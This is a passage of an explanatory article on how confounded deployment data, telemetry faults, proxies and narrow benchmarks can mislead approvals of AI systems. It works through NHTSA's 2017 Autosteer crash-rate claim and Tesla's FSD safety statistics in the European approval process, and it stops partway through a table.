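# Confounded deployment data and narrow benchmarks as evidence for approving AI-driven decisions

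## How good-looking evidence can mislead an approval

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or shape many routine decisions, such as which patient a nurse sees first, when a car brakes, which search result appears first, and which machine runs a program. Someone has to approve such a system before it goes into use or takes on a larger role, and that person usually relies on figures. A figure can be correct and honestly reported but measure something other than what the approver needs to know, which is whether this system, in this setting, makes things better than they would be without it. Documented cases involve Tesla's driver-assistance software in the United States and Europe, hospital prediction models, Microsoft's search engine Bing, OpenAI's model GPT-4o, systems code written by AI, and SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3, two sets of test tasks for AI agents.

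### Who approves, and on what evidence

The most formal approver is a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of AI-enabled medical devices to test them for safety and efficacy and submit the results before sale, according to comments the American Hospital Association sent to the US health department. For automated cars, much of the official evidence comes after the cars are on the road. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires from companies with automated cars, and the reports that California has collected from companies testing them.

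Hospitals also approve AI tools themselves. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the health department. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports from the same study that 82% of the hospitals with such tools evaluated them for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after deployment. These rates appear to include hospitals that checked only a few of their models, since ASTP found that fewer checked all or most of them. Three-quarters of hospitals had several bodies accountable for evaluation, which can mean more scrutiny or unclear responsibility. For 2023, Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* put the share that had checked accuracy on their own organisation's data at 61%. If the 2024 question did not have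 that restriction, the increase from 61% to 82% may not reflect more checking.

In a software company, the approver is often a product team deciding whether to ship a feature. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta et al., 2017), which draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, reports that most teams there compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to make the decision. At the smallest scale, a single engineer approves a change, increasingly one written by an AI model, and merges it into shared code because the tests passed and the program ran faster.

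All of them rely on two kinds of evidence. A *deployment signal* is a figure calculated from a system in real use and treated as evidence of how well it works, such as crashes per million miles, clicks per user, or cost per request. It often comes from *telemetry*, the data that a product automatically records and sends back while in use. A signal that counts events also needs an *exposure*, the amount of use over which the events occurred, such as miles driven. As Lin and colleagues point out, a company that drives more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash, so a crash count alone mixes software quality with fleet size.

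The other kind is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. When the system is an AI model, the score also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model during the test, which includes prompts, tools, memory handling, time limits and scoring. The *workload*, the mix of inputs or jobs a system receives, may be different in a benchmark than in real use. A benchmark holds conditions fixed but covers only a narrow workload. A deployment signal comes at least partly from the real workload, but many other conditions change at the same time.

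### Four different faults

Complaints about misleading metrics lump together at least four faults, which are worth separating because fixing one often leaves the others in place.

*Confounding* occurs when people credit a difference to one cause although another cause produced part or all of it. For example, a new model goes live in the same week as a holiday, a price cut or another team's release, and a performance metric improves. The improvement is real and accurately recorded, but people wrongly credit it to the model. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version addresses this problem because outside influences then affect both groups alike.

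In a *measurement change*, a figure moves because events are recorded or counted differently, while behaviour stays the same. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a case at Skype, Microsoft's calling service, where engineers ran a randomised test of a new way of delivering notifications to the iPhone app. They were surprised to find large changes in call figures, such as the share of attempted calls that connected. The app stores its telemetry in a fixed-size buffer, which drops old events when it fills up, and sends the data in batches over wifi. Under the new method, a notification kept the app awake for a few seconds longer, giving it more time to find wifi and send its batch. More records arrived, which changed the figures based on them. Figures based on data from Skype's own servers remained reliable. Randomisation did not prevent the problem, because the new notification method itself changed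 how many records arrived.

Faults in the software that runs a benchmark can also produce misleading evidence. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study of AI models that write tests for code, reports a fault in its own measuring software that could lower the results on only one side of the comparison. The result was a clean and highly significant difference, with no visible sign that it came from the software instead of the models. Automatic checks had already caught three earlier faults in the same study, including a crash that would have been mistaken for a genuine score of zero. The repair made the software stop with an error where it had previously produced a plausible wrong number.

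A *coverage gap* is a part of real use that the test tasks or the collected data do not represent. Every measurement may still be right for what it covers. The gap often arises during development, as *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (Amaral, 2024) describes for computer systems. Researchers have few benchmarks, so they tune a system's thresholds and constants on the same programs and inputs they later use to evaluate it. The final score then partly reflects how well the system fits those programs, and the gain on other programs is likely to be smaller. Deployment data have gaps too. The missing Skype records came disproportionately from phones that spent long periods away from wifi, so the collected data underrepresented those phones.

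The remaining fault is relying on a figure that doesn't track the outcome that matters. Most metrics are *proxies*, measurable quantities that people use in place of that outcome, and a proxy is wrong for an approval when the two move differently. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a team that moved a block of links higher up the page on the news portal MSN.com. The block's click-through rate, the share of displays that led to a click, fell by 40%. People usually take that rate as a sign of how good the content is. But it fell because displays rose by 200% while clicks rose by 74%, and revenue rose too. Here the proxy hid an improvement, and a proxy can just as easily make a harmful change look good.

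A single figure can have several faults. California's reports on automated cars recorded disengagements, which are occasions when automated driving stopped and a human took over. The state describes the reports as records of each company's activity, unsuited to comparing companies. According to Lin and colleagues, this is because a low count is only a proxy for safety and depends on the routes and conditions the company chose to test in. They add that California has since changed its reporting rules, so comparisons across years also mix two ways of counting.

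### Two invented examples

Both of these examples are invented and use round numbers. In the first, a company that runs a large online service installs an AI scheduler to decide which machine handles each request. On the same day, its engineers upgrade a software library that every request passes through. The dashboard shows that cost per request, set at 100 before these changes, has fallen to 90. The scheduler's owners ask for approval to use the scheduler more widely.

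Some machines, however, received the library upgrade but not the scheduler, and their cost also fell, from 100 to 91. Cost on the machines with both changes fell to 90, so the scheduler accounts for at most about 1 point of the 10-point drop. If the scheduler also carries a licence fee worth 3 points per request, which the dashboard leaves out, crediting it with the whole drop gives a net gain of 7 points, when it actually causes a net loss of at least about 2 points.

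This reading assumes that the upgrade-only machines resemble the others. If they are old machines that gain unusually much from the new library, the scheduler accounts for more than 1 point of the savings. If the cost of identical machines drifts by a point from day to day, the scheduler may have saved nothing. A *holdback*, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old system for comparison, removes the first problem. The scheduler might have saved more with the old library, because the scheduler and the new library remove the same waste, but the company is keeping the upgrade, so that possibility is not a reason to approve the scheduler.

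In the second example an AI model proposes a change to a program that runs jobs in bulk. The change saves 12% of the running time of short jobs and adds 20% to that of long ones. Short jobs make up 90% of the benchmark by running time, so the benchmark shows a saving:

0.9 × 12% − 0.1 × 20% = 10.8% − 2% = 8.8%

In real use, short and long jobs each take up half of the running time, and the same change produces a loss:

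0.5 × 12% − 0.5 × 20% = 6% − 10% = −4%

If *s* is the share of running time that goes to short jobs, the saving in per cent is 12*s* − 20(1 − *s*), or 32*s* − 20, which is positive only when *s* is above 62.5%. An engineer deciding on the merge needs to know whether short jobs take more than 62.5% of the running time in the real workload, and the score of 8.8% doesn't show this. Both component measurements are right, and weighting them by the real mix would give the correct total.

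The share of short jobs also depends on whether we count jobs or running time. If nine real jobs in ten are short, but each long job runs nine times as long as a short one, then short jobs are 90% of the jobs but half of the running time. A benchmark designer who looked at the job count and made 90% of the benchmark's jobs short would think the benchmark representative.

A scoring rule can also contain a hidden weighting. Amaral gives made-up running times for four programs on an old and a new system. The new system is 2.6 times faster by the average of the four speed-ups, but 2.6 times slower by the average of the new running times, each divided by the old time for the same program. It is 1.6 times faster by total running time, and no different by the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four ratios.

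### Why a favourable figure gets less scrutiny

Each fault can push a figure up or down, but the errors probably do not cancel out over many approvals, partly because people search harder for mistakes in results they did not expect. Amaral describes this habit among computer scientists. A team that expects its change to speed up a system readily accepts a measured speed-up, but inspects the experiment step by step if it measures a slowdown.

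*Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a 2004 study of 165 experiments in three molecular-biology laboratories. In 88% of cases where results did not match expectations, the scientists blamed the way the experiment was conducted. They gave matching results little or no scrutiny. They may often have been right to blame the method, but then some of the matching results presumably came from equally faulty methods and were accepted. Nuzzo also cites a 2011 analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, which found that more than one in ten p-values, a standard measure of statistical evidence, were wrong. Over 90% of the errors that changed whether a result counted as significant favoured what the researchers expected.

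Those researchers may have wanted their results as well as expected them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested the effect of expectation alone in a randomised experiment. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank read about six real trials of a type of school programme, all with positive effects, and then analysed data from a hypothetical trial of the same kind. The documentation explained that the code 99 meant a missing test score. Applicants who overlooked this were randomly assigned data that gave either the positive effect they expected or a negative one. The correct estimate was about zero. When the error gave the expected positive effect, 7.8% of applicants caught it. When it gave a negative effect, the rate was 1.41 percentage points higher, an increase of about 18%.

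The 18% estimate is only borderline significant and depends on a second comparison that Ferman and Finamor had not planned in advance; the planned one gave 1.03 points with a wide margin of error. Their claim that the same holds for *favourable* results is conjecture. It may matter more to an approver that roughly nine in ten applicants missed the error whichever result they got, and that better-trained applicants showed no sign of resisting the bias.

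A team that has built an AI system usually expects and wants it to work, so it delays the release to explain a bad result but accepts a good one without further checking. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because, as Lin and colleagues note, the operator of a deployed system often holds the most complete records of its use and failures and has an interest in the outcome.

Selection adds to the problem even where nobody is biased. If a company tries many changes and puts forward those with the best figures, it also tends to pick changes whose figures were inflated by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, examines a test in which a new button label at the software firm Optimizely appeared to raise clicks by 75%. About 22,000 visitors saw each version, but reliably detecting a more realistic gain of 5% would have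 required 688,000 per version. With the smaller sample, a true gain of 5% would reach statistical significance only about 7% of the time, and when it did, the measured gain would average 23%.

Kohavi, who has worked on such tests at Microsoft, Airbnb and Amazon, cites Twyman's law: any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. He estimates that about nine in ten of the extreme results he challenged had a fault that invalidated them. His estimate is from memory and covers only results that already looked suspicious. A saving of 8.8%, as in the invented benchmark, looks neither interesting nor different, so it would probably go unchallenged.

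Dmitriev and colleagues report that the team at Bing independently repeats an experiment whenever a key metric improves. In one case, a measure of user satisfaction showed a rare gain with a p-value of 0.029, which is below the usual limit of 0.05 but in the borderline range where false positives typically fall. The team reran the experiment with twice the traffic and found no significant change. Repeating an experiment catches gains that were due to chance, but errors from a telemetry fault or a wrong proxy would recur in the rerun.

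## Tesla's Autosteer and the 40 per cent fall in crashes

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was running on Autopilot, which combined a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The following month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation covering 43,781 cars.

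NHTSA closed its investigation on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. Investigators had used mileage and airbag data from Tesla to calculate how often airbags deployed per mile before and after the cars received Autosteer. *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing document, reports that the crash rate dropped by almost 40%. According to Electrek, a news site about electric cars, the rate fell from 1.3 crashes per million miles to 0.8. The agency explained in a footnote that these rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on.

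### From a check for defects to a safety claim

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the sentence the same day. Korosec (2017), in *Tesla's Autopilot Tech Has Made Its Cars 40% Safer*, wrote that the agency's data supported Musk's view that Autopilot prevents accidents and even saves lives. IoT World Today's *Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes* (2017) carried a similar Bloomberg story. In March 2018, after another driver using Autopilot died in California, Tesla issued a statement, which CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018) reprints in part. Tesla now claimed that the US government had found that Autopilot itself reduced crash rates by as much as 40%.

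NHTSA contradicted this in May 2018. The agency called its calculation a "cursory comparison" that did not assess how effective Autosteer was or whether it was switched on (Insurance Journal, 2018). It had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed *more*, which could have justified further investigation. A rough calculation can be enough for that kind of screening if its errors don't hide a rise in crashes, but the errors that came to light in 2019 could have hidden one.

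### Getting the data

NHTSA had not published the crash counts or mileage behind its crash rates. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics company in Maryland, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act on 24 February 2017. NHTSA said at the end of March that it expected to respond by mid-April. It did not, and the company sued in June. In July NHTSA refused the request, mainly because disclosure might harm Tesla's competitive position.

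Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* describes what followed, but it is not a neutral source, because the consultancy's president often works with Randy Whitfield, who runs Quality Control Systems. In September 2018 the judge ruled for neither side, but she found little merit in the claim of competitive harm or in NHTSA's claim that its method was part of a confidential deliberation. As far as she could tell, an official had divided airbag deployments by miles. NHTSA released the spreadsheet that November, 641 days after the request.

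Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) gives the figures behind the claimed fall. NHTSA counted 86 airbag-deployment crashes over 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 over 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell by 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a rough 95% interval for the fall runs from 21% to 52%, but there was a problem with the mileage data.

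NHTSA had asked Tesla for the mileage at which each car received Autosteer. Tesla instead sent two odometer readings, the last before installation and the first after it. The reason may be in the blacked-out passages of Tesla's public response. The two readings were equal, and so gave the exact mileage at installation, for only 5,714 cars, 13% of the total. The table gives the company's counts for the main groups of cars and the crash rates per million miles calculated from them.

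| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes and miles counted before | Crashes and miles counted after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and equal | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0m | 64 in 52.8m | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| Both missing (NHTSA apparently assumed the car was sold with Autosteer) | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5m | none | 0.77 |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7m | 45 in 63.2m | 1.59 | 0.71 |
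| Only the later one present | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4m | none | 0.59 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps in their records | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8m | 192 in 235.9m | 1.33 | 0.81 |

### How the missing miles raised the "before" rate

Hackaday's *Does Tesla's Autosteer Make Cars Less Safe* (2019), by a former government statistician, gives the example of a car that had no Autosteer at 20,000 miles and had it by 60,000. Autosteer could have been installed at any point in the 40,000 miles between, and NHTSA counted those miles in neither the "before" nor the "after" period. Over all the cars with such a gap, the uncounted miles came to 2.6 times the miles NHTSA counted as "before".

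For cars with only the later mileage reading, NHTSA counted the miles after that reading as "after" miles and counted no "before" miles. But it still counted the 15 crashes these cars had before Autosteer. Another three "before" crashes came from cars that supposedly had Autosteer from new, so 18 of the 86 "before" crashes had no matching miles.

Leaving out miles while keeping the crashes inflated the crash rate in both periods, but far more in the "before" period, which had fewer counted miles to begin with. Three invented cars show the effect. Each drives 20,000 miles before it gets Autosteer and 20,000 miles after, and has one crash in each period (an unrealistically high rate, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). Car A has exact mileage readings. Car B's last reading before installation is at 5,000 miles and its next is at 25,000. Car C has only the reading at 25,000.

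| Car | Crashes before | True miles before | Counted miles before | Crashes after | True miles after | Counted miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 1 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| C | 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 3 | 60,000 | 25,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Crashes per 100,000 miles | | 5 | 12 | | 5 | 6 |

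Autosteer makes no difference to these cars, which crash 5 times per 100,000 miles throughout. But the rate per 100,000 counted miles falls from 12 to 6, so Autosteer appears to halve the crash rate. Removing cars B and C from the data, including their crashes, would give the right answer here because the three cars are alike.

The real counts are just as sensitive. For the cars with some counted miles in both periods, whether their readings were equal or had a gap, the rate falls from 1.05 to 0.94, or by 11%, with the gap miles left out. If half of the gap miles belong to each period, the rate instead rises by about 4%. If all of them belong after installation, it falls by 41%, and if all of them belong before, it rises by about 70%. None of these is an estimate of what happened. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the uncounted miles were concentrated in cars with very few counted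 "before" miles, and inferred that the "before" period had lost more of its true mileage. That seems likely, but the spreadsheet doesn't show how much more.

### Why the complete records do not prove harm

The 5,714 cars with exact readings are free of this problem, and their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, called the 40% claim "definitively debunked". NHTSA's calculation does not support the claim, but the 59% figure should not replace it, for several reasons.

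The rise is based on 32 crashes before Autosteer and 64 after. If crashes are independent random events, the 95% interval for the rise is 4% to about 140%, which only just excludes no change.

A more serious problem is that the data include only cars that stayed in use long enough to receive Autosteer. If a crash wrote a car off before then, both the car and the crash are missing, whereas a car written off afterwards can still be included. This lowers the "before" crash rate and makes Autosteer look worse. The size of the effect is unknown, but Quality Control Systems Corp. notes that 83 of the 86 cars that crashed before receiving Autosteer were still driven after receiving it. Some cars do return to the road after an airbag crash, but a share this high suggests that written-off cars are missing.

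Cars that apparently had Autosteer from new had 0.77 crashes per million miles, almost the same as the complete-record cars without Autosteer, which is also hard to reconcile with a 59% rise. Hackaday asks why Autosteer would raise the crash rate so much in cars that received it later but not in cars that came with it. Perhaps the early owners drove less cautiously or tried out the new feature recklessly. Perhaps the early software was faulty, which is the only one of these explanations that would put the fault in Autosteer itself.

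The company also fitted a statistical model to the complete records. After allowing for mileage, it estimated that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times higher with Autosteer. In the same model, however, cars driven more miles were *less* likely to crash, which is probably not a real effect. The company suggests that crashed cars may cover fewer miles because they are off the road for repairs, or that even the complete records may be too inaccurate to use. It says it cannot judge whether the data are trustworthy.

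### Emergency braking, and miles with Autosteer off

Complete mileage data would not have shown what caused a change in the crash rate. In March 2017, before the data came out, Daily Kanban, a site about the car industry, pointed out that Tesla had added automatic emergency braking in March 2015, seven months before Autosteer. The cars already had collision warning. NHTSA's "before" period therefore included driving without emergency braking, and its "after" period did not. This confounds the comparison, because the new braking would have lowered the "after" rate in every group of cars, including the one where the rate rose.

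Daily Kanban went further and argued that emergency braking was the likelier cause of the whole 40% fall. It cited research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' research body, which found that collision warning and emergency braking together cut the rate at which cars ran into the one in front by 39%. The two figures are close but not comparable, because the insurers' figure covers only that type of crash, while NHTSA's covers every crash that set off an airbag, many of which emergency braking could not have prevented. It is also unclear how much of the fall remains once the missing miles are included.

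NHTSA could have checked for this, but it asked only about cars with the Autopilot hardware. Quality Control Systems Corp. notes that cars of the same models and years without Autopilot would have been a natural control group. If their crash rate had also fallen, Autosteer could not have caused that drop.

Autosteer was *installed* for all of the "after" miles, but drivers switched it on for only some of them, and Tesla's manual told them to use it only on highways and similar roads. Tesla has not released the number of miles these cars drove with Autosteer on. Unless having Autosteer also changes how people drive with it off, it can prevent only crashes that would have happened while it was on. For Autosteer to reduce airbag crashes by 40% overall, at least 40% of the crashes expected without it would have had to fall in those miles. If the share was exactly 40%, Autosteer would have had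 to prevent every one of them. Highways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so drivers would have had to use Autosteer very heavily to reach that share.

### The replies

NHTSA said in February 2019 that it was reviewing the reanalysis with interest and would comment as appropriate, according to Claims Journal. Its May 2018 statement had already narrowed what the figure meant but had not corrected the arithmetic. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that NHTSA had not received the kind of data from Tesla that would justify its confident claim. He did not consider this a scandal, because he thought an overworked agency had made a rough calculation that other people then gave more weight than anyone had intended.

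In its longer reply, which appears in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, Tesla objected that the reanalysis had dismissed all but 5,714 of the cars, which represented about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. It added that NHTSA had found no defects, and that its own newer figures showed fewer accidents with Autopilot on. (Similar figures come up in the European approval of Tesla's driver assistance.) Whitfield answered that he had accounted for all 43,781 cars and had put all the data online.

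Whitfield is right on this point, because most of the reanalysis is about how NHTSA treated the cars outside the complete group. The share of miles is a fair reason not to judge the Autopilot of 2019 by cars from 2016, because Tesla had changed the software several times. But NHTSA's 40 per cent figure came from the same older cars, and Tesla was still citing it in 2018.

### Crashes that Tesla did not know about

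All of these calculations take the number of crashes as given. NHTSA later examined how completely Tesla records crashes in a much larger Autopilot investigation, EA22002, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says that gaps in Tesla's telemetry make the actual crash rate with Autopilot on uncertain. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna is undamaged. Tesla also mostly receives data on crashes that fire an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the bonnet's pedestrian protection, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found crashes that had happened with Autopilot on but that telemetry had never reported to Tesla.

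An airbag count is therefore an incomplete proxy for crashes in general. If it misses the same share of crashes in both periods, both rates are too low but the comparison between them still holds. That share may have changed, however. Quality Control Systems Corp. suggests that fast crashes on rural roads are especially likely to go unreported, and it quotes a 2018 announcement in which Tesla said it had introduced a completely new telemetry stream for crashes. Comparing Tesla with other makers is also difficult. Most of the makers NHTSA asked relied on customers to report crashes, so Tesla could have more reports simply because its cars send them automatically.

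For that reason, in EA22002 the agency examined individual crashes rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 by type. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. They could measure how long the hazard was visible for 109 crashes, and in 59 of these it was visible for at least five seconds. They concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. By then Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million in the United States.

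In 2017 NHTSA had accepted Tesla's precautions against inattentive drivers as adequate. The later finding covers more cars and newer software, so it does not prove that the earlier judgement was wrong at the time. It describes how certain crashes happen, but without data on the miles driven on Autopilot, it cannot show whether Autopilot made those cars crash more or less often.

### Using other crashes in place of miles

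Mileage data is often missing, so road-safety researchers use a method called *quasi-induced exposure*, which doesn't need it. They choose a type of crash that the safety feature should not affect and use the number of those crashes as a measure of how much the cars were driven. For emergency braking, they usually count how often cars are hit from behind, because a car's own brakes should do little to prevent this and cars that spend more time in traffic are hit more often. They then calculate the ratio of crashes in which cars hit the vehicle in front to crashes in which they are hit from behind, and compare it between cars with and without the feature.

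PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this method against real mileage. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between car makers and NHTSA, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it. Nine makers supplied mileage for 8.6 million vehicles, though Tesla was not one of them. MITRE matched these to police crash records from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking had hit the vehicle in front 6,104 times and had been hit from behind 25,925 times. For cars without it the numbers were 5,213 and 10,502. The raw comparison is:

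(6,104 ÷ 25,925) ÷ (5,213 ÷ 10,502) = 0.235 ÷ 0.496 = 0.47

So cars with emergency braking had about 53% fewer of the relevant crashes for each crash in which another car hit them. PARTS estimated a 48% reduction after adjusting for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet. The reduction was 50% when measured against actual miles driven instead of crashes in which another car hit them.

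| Feature and type of crash | Reduction using miles (95% interval) | Reduction using crashes as exposure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking; hitting the vehicle in front | 50% (47 to 53) | 48% (44 to 51) |
| Lane-departure warning with lane keeping; leaving the road alone | 13% (−25 to 40) | 15% (3 to 26) |

The agreement on emergency braking is good evidence for the method. The agreement on lane systems is much weaker evidence, because the mileage-based interval is so wide that almost any plausible estimate would have agreed with it.

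PARTS also used the mileage to test the assumption that emergency braking doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. Cars with the feature were hit about 6% less often per mile, with an interval of 1% to 10%, though the interval included zero in a version of the model that treated each vehicle separately. If the effect is real, the method slightly understates the benefit, because equipped cars appear to have driven less than they did. Correcting for this would raise the estimate from 48% to about 51%. A difference in driving style would be harder to correct for. If careful people are more likely to buy cars with emergency braking, they will hit fewer cars for that reason too, and counting how often others hit them won't reveal it. The mileage data had no information on drivers' age or sex, or on the roads where they drove.

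The study was also missing some mileage data, but handled the gaps differently from NHTSA in 2017. When a vehicle had too few odometer readings, PARTS excluded both the vehicle and its crashes, so it did not count crashes without the corresponding miles. Only about 44% of the crashed vehicles in the chosen models and states had usable mileage, so the sample may not represent the rest. When a vehicle had readings before and after a date, PARTS estimated the mileage in between and checked these estimates against known readings. The error was generally under 500 miles, even when the readings were two years apart.

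Insurance data also suggest a clearer benefit from emergency braking than from steering assistance. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Removed Autopilot. The Data Says Safety Wasn't Lost* (2026) describes insurers' studies in which emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, while systems like Autopilot bring no clear reduction in crash claims overall. A 2018 insurance study cited by Quality Control Systems Corp. found 13% fewer collision claims for the Model S with Autopilot enabled, about a third the size of NHTSA's 40% figure. It found no significant effect on injury claims or on claims for damage to other people's property.

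PARTS, like NHTSA in 2017, recorded only whether a car had a feature, not whether it was on. This probably matters little for emergency braking, which is normally on by default. It matters more for lane keeping, which many drivers switch off, so a weak result could mean that the system does little or that people seldom use it. PARTS says future studies most need to measure miles driven with a feature switched on.

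## Crash statistics in the European approval of Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla never released the number of miles its cars drove with Autosteer on during the period covered by the 2017 figure. It does publish this mileage for a newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD also works in towns, where it stops at traffic lights and makes turns, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains legally responsible. The mileage lets Tesla calculate how often its cars crash with FSD on, and the company has used those crash rates to seek approval in Europe.

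### From a letter in 2024 to a possible vote in December 2026

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In the European Union, a national vehicle authority must approve a system first. Tesla approached the Dutch authority, RDW, in late 2024. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, Tesla sent RDW a letter that November with a link to its own safety report, and claimed that more use of Full Self-Driving (FSD) "leads to safer roads".

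FSD does several things that the UN rules on driver assistance forbid, so Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39. Tesla wanted FSD to start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, to let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and sometimes to exceed the speed limit to match traffic. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a watchdog group that opposes the approval, explains that a national authority can approve a technology that does not fit the common rules, at first only for its own country. Other countries may recognise that approval or wait for an EU-wide decision. RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, after about 18 months of testing.

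Eleven more countries have since allowed it. Cook's *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* lists Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Slovenia and, most recently, Italy. Together with the Netherlands, they have close to 30% of the EU's population. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

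A committee of national experts discussed FSD in June and October without voting. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that the draft agenda for 15 December lists the Dutch request "with possible vote", and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also says a vote is possible that day. Germany has said it will vote in favour, while France has said it won't authorise the system in its present form. If the EU rejects the request, the Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months and every national approval based on it to end too. Tesla has already made concessions by renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and cutting the margin by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%.

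### Tesla's comparison with the average American car

Soon after the Dutch decision, a Tesla policy manager emailed slides to Swedish regulators. They included the claims that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. Reuters notes that the second claim assumes that a Tesla with FSD replaces every US vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and is at least seven times safer than each of them.

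A more basic problem with the seven-fold ratio is that Tesla counts different kinds of crash for the two groups, which makes the average driver look worse. For its own cars, Tesla counts "major collisions", in which an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. For the US average, it takes a federal estimate of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and compares it with the miles driven by all US vehicles. In many towed cars, no airbag fired. The federal estimate also appears to include every vehicle in such a crash, even those that were not towed.

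Tesla used tow-away crashes because the alternatives it considered fit even less well. One federal series covers all crashes reported to the police, about 72% of which damage only property, and another covers only fatal crashes. This is a fair reason to prefer tow-away crashes to those two, but Tesla still needed to correct for the remaining difference. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal told NHTSA in a letter that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

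The cars being compared also differ in age. The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety features that new cars have. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), a critique by a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, shows how much this matters on highways. Tesla reported one major collision per 1.5 million miles for the US average, one per 5 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with modern safety features, and one per 8.9 million for Teslas with FSD on. Teslas with FSD on therefore drove 5.9 times as many miles per major collision as the US average, but only 1.8 times as many as Teslas with FSD off.

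Tesla also reports separate US averages for highways and other roads, and for minor collisions. The federal sources don't provide these in a comparable form, so Tesla derived them by applying the proportions in its own hand-driven fleet to the overall US rate. Any error in that rate carries over to the derived averages, so the claim of seven times fewer minor collisions does not independently support the claim about major ones.

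Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. If FSD steers into danger, the driver takes over, and the car hits something ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. The 30-second window would include that crash, but also crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. It would be reasonable to report the crash rate under both windows.

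The last mismatch is in how crashes are recorded. Tesla's telemetry misses some crashes, as NHTSA found with Autopilot, and Koopman knows of several fatal ones from which Tesla says it received no data. Police reports do not depend on the car transmitting data, but NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. This underreporting lowers the US average, which makes Tesla look worse by comparison. It is unclear whether this outweighs the effect of Tesla's missing data for crashes serious enough to deploy an airbag.

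### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids several of these problems. Tesla calls this the most direct comparison, and it is the main one in *Article 39*, the company's online collection of evidence for the European exemption. The table gives Tesla's North American results for January to October 2025. The manually driven cars have automatic emergency braking and similar features. The totals and rounded shares are calculated from Tesla's counts.

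| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
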